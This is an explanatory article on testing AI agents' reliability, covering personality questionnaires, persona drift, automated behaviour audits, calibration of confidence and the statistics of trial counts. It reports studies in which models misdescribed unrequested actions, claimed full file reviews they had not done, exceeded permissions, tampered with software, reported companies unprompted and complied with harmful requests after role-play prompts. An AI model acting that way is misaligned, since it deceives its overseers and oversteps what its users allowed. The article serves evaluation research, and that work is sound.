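Asking a model about its standards is quick, but its answer may not match its behaviour. To check, a tester describes a case and asks what the model would do, then puts the model in that case in a separate conversation, so that its answer can't influence what it does. Suppose an airline asks its agent 50 times whether it would keep to the refund policy if a customer demanded an exception, and the agent always says yes. If the agent then gives in to 12 of 50 insistent simulated customers, its answers are consistent with each other but don't match its behaviour in about a quarter of the cases.

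In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about their personality and self-control, then five tasks. One task measured *sycophancy*, a tendency to go along with other people's opinions. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing view. Across the tasks, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists have found in people, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

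Instructing the models to be agreeable made them rate themselves as much more agreeable but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy. Larger models tended to match the human pattern better, although only Qwen3 235B was clearly better than chance.

These results are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they may seem, because Han and colleagues looked for links found in people, such as one between self-control and less stereotyping, and a model could behave consistently without showing them. Asking a model about a specific behaviour and then observing that same behaviour is a more direct test.

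In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models describe a working day in the first person and fill in a questionnaire about symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), scored from 0 to 36. Models with no assigned character rated themselves 14.7 on average, but model graders that read their descriptions gave them 2.2. The gap is between two kinds of statement, since the descriptions are also just text, but it shows how much a self-rating can depend on the form of the question.

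A tester can give the model choices instead of asking it to describe itself. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and models choose which potions to learn to brew in a game. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly. Runs of the same model varied little. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act like the student participants made their choices only slightly more like people's.

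### The case for and against personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires are standardised and cheap to run, and they come with results from thousands of people for comparison. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes earlier research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores hardly changed over about four months and two versions of the model, but did shift when prompts assigned it a character. The paper therefore calls the stability of the model's personality traits ambiguous.

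Some models give different answers when the questions come in a different order. *CAPE* (2025) tested four models that are now old. Grouping the questions by trait changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were as steady as people.

A more basic problem is that a model may favour one end of the scale whatever the question. Good questionnaires guard against this with pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Suppose a person and a model rate their agreement from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. The trait score is 3 plus half the difference between the two ratings, and the bias is the average of the two ratings minus 3:

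| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait score (anxiety) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Model | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The model agrees with both statements, so its answers don't measure anxiety. But it would score 4 for anxiety on a questionnaire with only statements of the first kind, and 2 on one with only statements of the second kind. An evaluator could therefore make the same model look anxious or calm by choosing which kind to include.

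*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this method to 56 models and 20,993 people, using a 300-statement questionnaire. People who agreed more with the worried statements tended to agree less with the calm ones (correlation −0.82). Among models, the correlation was +0.68. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement.

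The ten proprietary models in the study were less biased than the open ones but still showed some bias. Meyer and colleagues measured differences between models, so their results don't rule out a stable tendency in any particular model. They do show that a questionnaire needs a balance of opposite statements. Choice tasks need similar balancing, because a model that always picks option B will seem to prefer risk if B is always the gamble.

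Even a balanced questionnaire may not predict how a model will respond to users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real queries from sources such as chatbot logs and advice columns. Each query had five possible responses, many of them linked to particular values or traits through human ratings. The researchers calculated how likely each of eight open models was to give each response, then used these probabilities to rank each model's values and traits.

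Two questionnaires on the same traits gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.77, and two on values reached 0.74. The correlations between questionnaires and responses were only 0.11 to 0.31. For people, questionnaire results did help predict which responses they identified with. When the researchers reworded the questionnaires to make it less obvious what each item measured, the models' answers became less consistent, which suggests that part of their consistency came from recognising the trait. The method scores prepared responses, which may not resemble what a model would write itself.

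An airline could still use a balanced questionnaire as an easy way to spot warning signs, such as a sudden shift in its agent's answers after an update. But it shouldn't infer from a high honesty score that the agent will tell customers the truth.

### Drift in long conversations

Models usually act as helpful assistants, but they can drift away from this manner during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, as it played 275 roles such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. They then subtracted the average for these roles from the average for the model's usual manner to get a direction, the "Assistant Axis". An answer's position along this axis shows how close the model is to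 its usual manner.

The researchers then had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed close to their usual manner when helping with programming or writing, but drifted from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change from its previous answer, so conversation length was probably not the main cause of the drift. A model that has drifted during an emotional exchange may therefore return to its usual manner when the user asks for a checklist. To separate the effects of length and subject, a tester can insert the same matched pairs early and late in both practical and emotional conversations.

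Drift isn't necessarily harmful, but Lu and colleagues found that the further a model had moved from its usual manner, the more often it complied with harmful requests, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. They assigned the models roles in a first message and made a harmful request in the next. Playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel, although both roles were about equally far from the usual manner. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

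A user can also make a model drop its standards by assigning it a role designed for that purpose. The three models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of harmful questions asked directly, but to 65.3–88.5% when a prompt first told them to play a character likely to comply. The researchers reduced this by setting a minimum position on the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the model's position falls to 3, the software adds 2 along that direction and leaves everything else unchanged. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

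Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues studied a different kind of drift, in which a model gradually stops playing an assigned character. The models played characters with different levels of ADHD symptoms and talked to a neutral partner for 18 turns. For characters with severe symptoms, the models' self-ratings rose by 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18 while graders' ratings fell by 3.5, so a tester who relied only on self-ratings would have missed the change. The graders' ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

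Part of the fall may have come from the graders. Agreement among the three model graders dropped from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Five psychologists had agreed closely with the graders, but on 20 descriptions of a working day rather than on long conversations. People who audit a grader should read conversations as long as those where its scores indicate drift.

### Automated behaviour audits

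Writing hundreds of long conversations by hand takes too long, so researchers increasingly have models do it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool in which an auditor model plays the user, invents the surrounding files and tools, and tries different approaches on the model under test. A grader model then scores the conversation on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions.

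Anthropic also used Petri to change one feature of a situation at a time, much as in a matched pair. Models worked inside fictional companies and came across evidence of wrongdoing, and the grader recorded whether they reported it to outsiders without being told to. They were less likely to do so when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved, which is sensible. But some still tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the files explicitly described the dumping as harmless. They apparently reacted to how the story was told, with its talk of keeping things "under wraps".

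Petri is meant for discovering unexpected behaviour. Researchers can use *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) to measure how common a known behaviour is. It takes a description of one behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, plays them through and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The team measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model.

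They also tested Bloom on models with hidden instructions to behave in odd ways. For nine of the ten quirks, Bloom distinguished these models from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

When the team ran each scenario five times, scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages. An average of 5 may therefore come from conversations that could score high or low, and a single run of such a scenario is weak evidence about the model. Results also depend on the auditor. The gap between a model instructed to become ever more enthusiastic and its ordinary version was about 1 point with GPT-5 as the auditor, compared with about 6 points with the other auditors. A firm that compares two agents should use the same version of the auditor for both.

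The graders need checking as well. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated at 0.86 with people's scores on 40 Bloom conversations. But those conversations covered 12 behaviours, and three or four conversations per behaviour are too few to show that the grader is reliable on any one of them. In Anthropic's early experiments with Petri, two gradings of the same conversation by the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 appeared more lenient towards some of OpenAI's models than other graders were. Anthropic averaged the scores over five auditors and five graders to reduce such biases, and recommends that people read a representative sample of the conversations.

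Audits can reveal a gap between what a model does and what it later says it did. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested, then misdescribed them when questioned. Anthropic saw this combination more often in Grok 4 than in any other model it tested.

Simulated users are often unconvincing, which makes models more likely to recognise that they are being tested. Petri's first auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in real chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. For the second version, Anthropic rewrote the starting instructions and added a model that rejects implausible messages. These changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. However, the changes made opportunities for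 bad behaviour less obvious, and some models overlooked them, so the drop in surprising actions doesn't prove that the models would behave better.

Developers now use these tools to help assess new models. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it transferred the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, includes more than 170 starting scenarios, and users can add their own.

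*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) makes its audits realistic by starting each one with the record of a real, harmless programming session, which the auditor then continues for several turns. An airline that replays last month's requests could borrow this method by making two copies of each conversation up to just before the agent decided on the refund, then having the simulated customer stay friendly in one and become angry in the other.

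## Finding out whether failures can be foreseen

An airline's agent will get some refunds wrong however carefully the airline audits it, and the damage depends partly on whether staff can tell which refunds to check. Suppose the airline makes 1,000 refunds a month and has time to check 150. One agent gets 100 wrong, all among the 150 requests that involve partly used tickets, so staff check those and correct every mistake. Another agent gets only 20 wrong, but with no pattern, so checking 150 of its refunds will catch about three mistakes and leave about 17.

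The agent that fails five times as often therefore does less harm. Rabanser and colleagues found that safety engineers also prefer failures they expect to rarer ones that come without warning. But if nobody checks anything, the agent that fails less often is the better choice.

The type of ticket is one possible warning. Another is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success.

### Three scores for stated confidence

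*Calibration error* measures how far stated confidence is from the actual success rate. The evaluator groups tasks by confidence, often into ten ranges of equal width, and finds the gap between the average confidence and the success rate in each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each group.

*Discrimination*, which papers usually call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation scores 1. A tie normally counts as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues gives ties no credit, so it is worth checking how the software treats ties before comparing scores.

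The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success is 1 and a failure is 0. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of ten tasks and succeeds on seven. All ten tasks fall in one confidence group, so the calibration error is 0.9 − 0.7, or 0.2. The successes and failures have the same stated confidence, so there is no discrimination between them. The Brier score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10, or 0.25. The table compares this with two other ways the agent could have rated the same tasks.

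| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 90% on the seven successes, 30% on the three failures | 0.16 | 1 | 0.03 |

If a system succeeds on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. Calibration is also easier to repair than the ability to tell successes from failures. If past results show that tasks given 90% confidence succeed only 70% of the time, software can replace 90% with 70%, but it can't separate a success from a failure that got the same number.

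The Princeton group's predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so an agent can score well without any discrimination between tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail. The most accurate agent on the group's dashboard succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and scores 0.81 for predictability. It would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% confidence on every task. This matters because recent models in the study improved in calibration but not in discrimination on GAIA.

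### Asking the agent

The simplest way to estimate a model's chance of success is to ask the model before, during or after the work. The answers are usually too high. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read only the descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chance of solving them. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

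Seeing the finished work doesn't necessarily help an agent judge whether a task succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult software tasks. For each model, a separate agent built on that model estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code or from the finished change.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
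|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The margins of error are wide, so the small advantage of the earlier estimates could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and named the exact setting that would be hard to get right. The agent that saw the finished change estimated 82%, but the change failed.

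Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT. But GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for successes and failures, so they were no more useful for choosing which changes to check. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to fit the actual results reduced the error to 0.01, much as stating 70% every time does in the example above.

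Estimates of a run's chance of success can rise or fall as the run goes on. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged partial records of runs, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more for runs that succeeded than for runs that failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite drift in Claude Sonnet models, which gave an estimate after every action and became more overconfident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the difference, but an agent in the middle of a job may also judge it differently from one that only reads the record.

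In web research, an agent's final confidence estimate is much more informative than its estimate halfway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on questions that mostly required long searches. Discrimination averaged 0.85 at the end of a run but only about 0.60 at the halfway point. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence applied to one they later dropped. On command-line tasks, where changes to files make it harder to start over, three of the models reached 0.66 to 0.78 by the halfway point.

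Even at the end, the research agents were badly overconfident. Their average confidence was 65%, and they succeeded on about 31% of runs.

The research agent may differ from the software reviewers because it can compare its answer with every clue in the question, while the reviewers could read the code but not run it. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also reports that tools for verifying results keep agents' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, whereas web search makes them severely overconfident. An airline could let its agent recalculate a refund with a separate program before asking the agent how sure it is.

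### Agreement, internal signals and outside judges

An evaluator can also run a task several times and treat agreement between the results as confidence. Li and colleagues tried this with eight runs per task on two models. Agreement was generally slightly worse at separating successes from failures than the stated confidence from a single run. It also requires finished runs, so it can't give an early warning, and it misses mistakes the agent repeats every time, such as always leaving out a cancellation fee.

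Evaluators can also estimate a model's confidence from internal signals, such as the probabilities it computes for its tokens, instead of asking the model. Developers of closed models often don't release these signals, and on a long task they may reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the task itself. In the study by Li and colleagues, they distinguished successes from failures less well than stated confidence did, for every model on every benchmark.

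Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence estimates that matched the result of a run. In a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and it still had trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An airline could use such an agent to send difficult requests to staff, but not to pick the best of five attempts at one refund.

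Hathidara also found that, in two of three test environments, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence score. Any confidence score should therefore have to beat a simple predictor like this.

Other models can judge a finished run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that these judges detected failed runs fairly well, scoring about 70% on software tasks and 88% on command-line tasks. The score combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that were correct. The judges seldom identified the step where the run went wrong, and two of them did so in only 18% to 19% of software runs. Staff would know which runs to check but would still have to find the mistake themselves.

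### What people expect from a capable system

People who use an agent often have no confidence score, so they use its earlier answers to judge what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such judgements. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

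The researchers used these examples to predict which questions people would give to various models. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people gave them, because people expected too much of them. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and one that can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Someone who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with all their maths, and will then get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first only for arithmetic.

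*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on sums, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they still failed on some questions that people find easy. With few exceptions, users had to check answers at every level of difficulty. Earlier models often gave no real answer, which was obvious, whereas later ones gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they considered difficult.

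The error rates in both studies are now out of date. The studies tested single answers, and Zhou and colleagues excluded models that use tools or extended reasoning.

More recent work shows that capable agents still fail at things a user would take for granted. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files for jobs such as a security audit. Each set was small enough for every model to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though reading one distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it.

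In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that looked at every file.

Smyth and colleagues did not measure what people expected, so their results don't show whether people have become better at predicting AI errors since 2024. But a manager who reads a sharp analysis of one security flaw is unlikely to suspect that the agent never opened the next file. The manager is more likely to notice the omission by checking the software's record of opened files than by reading the agent's report.

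### When to hand a task to a person

Suppose it costs the airline $6 in staff time to check a refund and $60 if a wrong refund goes unnoticed. A check is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 6/60, or 10%, so staff should check every refund with less than a 90% chance of being right. In general:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of an unnoticed mistake)

If staff catch only 80% of the mistakes in the work they check, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above 6 / (0.8 × 60), or 12.5%. The threshold therefore drops to 87.5%.

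The formula needs the real chance of success, which may be far from an agent's stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so a model should have accepted any job it had more than a 50% chance of completing. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After several jobs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

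The airline should therefore use the success rate it has recorded at each level of the agent's stated confidence. To measure that rate, staff must also check a random sample of the refunds the agent was sure about.

Even good discrimination may not justify skipping checks. In the web research study, about 62% of runs failed on average. Checking answers with a final confidence below 90% would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the checked answers would have been wrong. With a threshold of 80%, checking would have caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of the checked answers would have been wrong. The table applies these averages to 1,000 answers, assuming that checking an answer always reveals any mistake and that each missed mistake costs $60.

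| Answers checked | Number checked | Mistakes missed | Total cost if a check costs $6 | Total cost if a check costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 620 | $37,200 | $37,200 |
| Confidence below 80% | 300 | 335 | $21,900 | $29,100 |
| Confidence below 90% | 535 | 149 | $12,150 | $24,990 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | $6,000 | $30,000 |

When a check costs $6, the company should check every answer, because about a third of the answers with at least 90% confidence are wrong. Checking only the answers below 90% confidence is cheaper overall only when a check costs more than about $19.

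Handing tasks over earlier would save some of the agent's work, but halfway through a run the 90% threshold would have flagged about 93% of runs, most of them no more likely to fail than average. When the agent only does research and changes nothing, the company can wait for the final answer before deciding whether to hand the task over. An airline has to decide sooner, after the agent has worked out the refund but before it pays.

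## How many trials a reliability claim needs

Before an airline lets its AI agent pay refunds without a check, it needs to know how low the agent's failure rate must be and how many test runs would show that the rate is that low. The acceptable rate depends on the work, so the airline can set it before seeing any results.

### The failure rate a job can bear

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent that handles 20 requests a day fails about once every seven weeks, while a service that handles 100,000 tasks a day fails 100 times a day. If each failure costs $60 to fix, the service loses $6,000 a day, but if each sends $20,000 to the wrong account, it could lose $2 million a day.

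It also matters whether a person checks the result. In general:

highest acceptable failure rate = harmful failures the operator can accept / (number of tasks × share of failures that nobody catches)

Suppose the service handles 100,000 tasks a day and can accept ten uncorrected mistakes a day.

| Who checks | Failures that nobody catches | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every result carefully | 5% | 1 in 500 |
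| A person approves every result with little attention | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Nobody | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

An agent has to be 20 times as reliable without checks as with careful checks. The situation in the middle row is a common danger, because people who watch a competent system tend to stop looking closely. Hsu and colleagues therefore classify an agent's autonomy by what its reviewers actually do. Their scale for banks runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. At T2, a person approves every important action. If the logs show that reviewers accept nearly everything by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a listed hazard. To measure how much reviewers catch, a bank can occasionally insert a wrong proposal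 and block it before it takes effect.

The kind of action matters as well as the degree of autonomy. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to reverse. Based on actions alone, they consider an agent that reads records on its own less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, although access to sensitive data can change that. An airline can likewise require much higher reliability for payments than for look-ups.

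### What a clean record shows

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean runs can work out which failure rates would have made such a result unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest rate still compatible with the result solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so:

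p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the tester can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Putting it below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs, because the exact formula, ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), gives 2,994.2. The 95% confidence means that an agent that fails 1 in 1,000 times or more would produce 2,995 clean runs at most 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% chance that this particular agent fails less often than that.

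Good agents often fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the required maximum, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

Developers sometimes report a test with no failures as a percentage. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Fifty independent cases without a failure would show a large improvement on 48%, but the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be 5.8%. With a thousand cases, it would be 0.3%.

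Even then, the limit would apply only to situations like those in the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran simulations in which an agent could tamper with software that other people rely on. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do so without authorisation. This finding is compatible with the 0% result, but someone who had read only that result would have expected the opposite.

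### What one failure does to the number

If the tester sees one failure, the highest compatible rate is the one at which the chance of no more than one failure is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.74/n. A single failure in 2,995 runs therefore raises the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

| Failures seen | Upper limit after n runs | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
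|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | about 7,750 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose she plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure and decides to continue to 4,742. This gives the agent a second way to pass, so an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the airline repairs the agent after the failure, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

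A lenient grader weakens the result too. If it detects only 80% of failures, 2,995 runs without a reported failure put the true failure rate below 1 in 800, rather than below 1 in 1,000.

### Why ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

All these figures assume independent runs. Runs of the same task usually aren't independent, because a request that defeats an agent once will probably defeat it again. If a tester runs m tasks k times each, and r is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task, then:

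effective number of trials = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 100 tasks, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of trials is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. The 1,000 runs therefore estimate the average success rate only as precisely as 182 independent trials would. The table shows other ways to divide the same 1,000 runs.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Effective trials if r is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
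| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

However often the tester repeats the original 100 tasks, the effective number will never exceed 100/0.5, or 200.

To estimate the correlation, the tester needs the overall success rate s and the share D of pairs of runs of the same task that end differently:

r = 1 − D / (2s(1 − s))

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and two runs of the same task disagree 9% of the time, the correlation between runs, r, is 1 − 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench imply a correlation of about 0.63. At that correlation, running 100 tasks three times each would give about as much information as 133 independent trials.

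If the agent never fails during testing, the formula for r divides zero by zero, so the tester can't estimate the correlation from the results. In the worst case, the agent always fails on certain tasks and never on others. Ten successful runs of each of 100 tasks would then count as only 100 trials and put the failure rate below 3%, while 1,000 independent successes would put it below 0.3%. Unless the tester has other evidence about the correlation, she should use the number of tasks as the number of trials.

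New tasks are therefore the better purchase for a claim about a whole job. Extra runs make sense when the airline wants to know how often one particular request goes wrong, or when tasks cost much more to write than to run. Survey statisticians have a formula for the best number of runs per task:

k = √[(cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (1 − r) / r]

Suppose a new task costs $90 to write and check, each run costs $10, and r is 0.5. The best number of runs per task is then √9, or 3. With $12,000, the airline could run 100 tasks three times each, for 150 effective trials. Running 120 tasks once each would give 120 effective trials, and running 63 tasks ten times each would give about 115.

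As with matched pairs, near-copies of one request add little.

### When testing alone cannot be enough

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is far too strict for testing to confirm. The zero-failure rule requires about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which is roughly 340,000 years. A thousand copies of the system running day and night would need about 340 years.

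Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a common workaround, running several separately written programs and comparing their results. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million runs. But a tester would need about 3 million runs to confirm that figure directly, and can't assume the failures are independent because that is the point in dispute. The same problem arises when one model checks another's work.

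Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record implies about the future. A version of their argument for separate runs starts from a tester who considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m will also be clean is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

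If a tester has no other evidence about an agent's failure rate, a long test without a failure implies only about a 50% chance that the same number of further trials will also be free of failures. For example, an agent that has made 3,000 refunds without a mistake has about a 50% chance of making the next 3,000 without one. For a 99% chance, it would first need to make about 297,000 refunds without a mistake. A tester who has good reasons from outside the test to expect a low failure rate could be more confident.

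For many jobs, a company can afford 2,995 runs. But Rabanser and colleagues say that high-stakes, unsupervised work requires reliability of up to 99.999%, which takes about 300,000 runs without a failure to demonstrate. The computing may still be affordable, but somebody has to write enough different tasks. A grader that wrongly fails 1 run in 1,000 would also report about 300 failures by a perfect agent, and people would have to read them all.

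### Evidence from outside the test

One reply is to combine test results with other reasons for confidence in a structured argument, which engineers call a safety case. If the payment software rejects any refund above the price of the ticket, the airline can show that the agent won't pay out a million dollars without a billion test runs, provided it shows that the limit works and that the agent has no other way to pay. Hsu and colleagues prefer this kind of control to a written rule against an action. But the argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such reasoning could justify figures as extreme as one in a billion.

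An airline can also release the agent in stages. If the agent handles its first 3,000 refunds without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, so the next 3,000 should produce at most about three failures on average. If the airline jumps to 300,000 refunds instead, a failure rate just under that limit would produce about 300 failures on average. A staged release also measures the agent on real requests, which can differ from test cases, but its mistakes affect real customers, and the record is only meaningful if the airline notices the failures.

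*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) tries to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A single run can rarely distinguish a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer from one with no chance, because both will almost always pass. The researchers therefore estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each request, either from many sampled answers or from the probabilities the model computes for a particular harmful text. They found that the highest probability in a set of requests rises in a regular way as the set grows, so they could fit the pattern on a small set and extend it to a larger one.

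The following made-up figures have the kind of pattern they found:

| Number of requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer | How the evaluator knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |

The exponent halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the developer ran each of the first 1,000 requests once, almost certainly none would produce a harmful answer, but among 100,000 requests the developer should expect at least one that often does.

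Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts of behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts by a model to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. But a forecast can be wrong if the pattern changes beyond the measured range, or if real requests differ from the test requests, as they will when someone tries to make the model misbehave. The evaluator must also decide in advance which behaviour to look for. For an agent, estimating the probability for one task may take many long runs.

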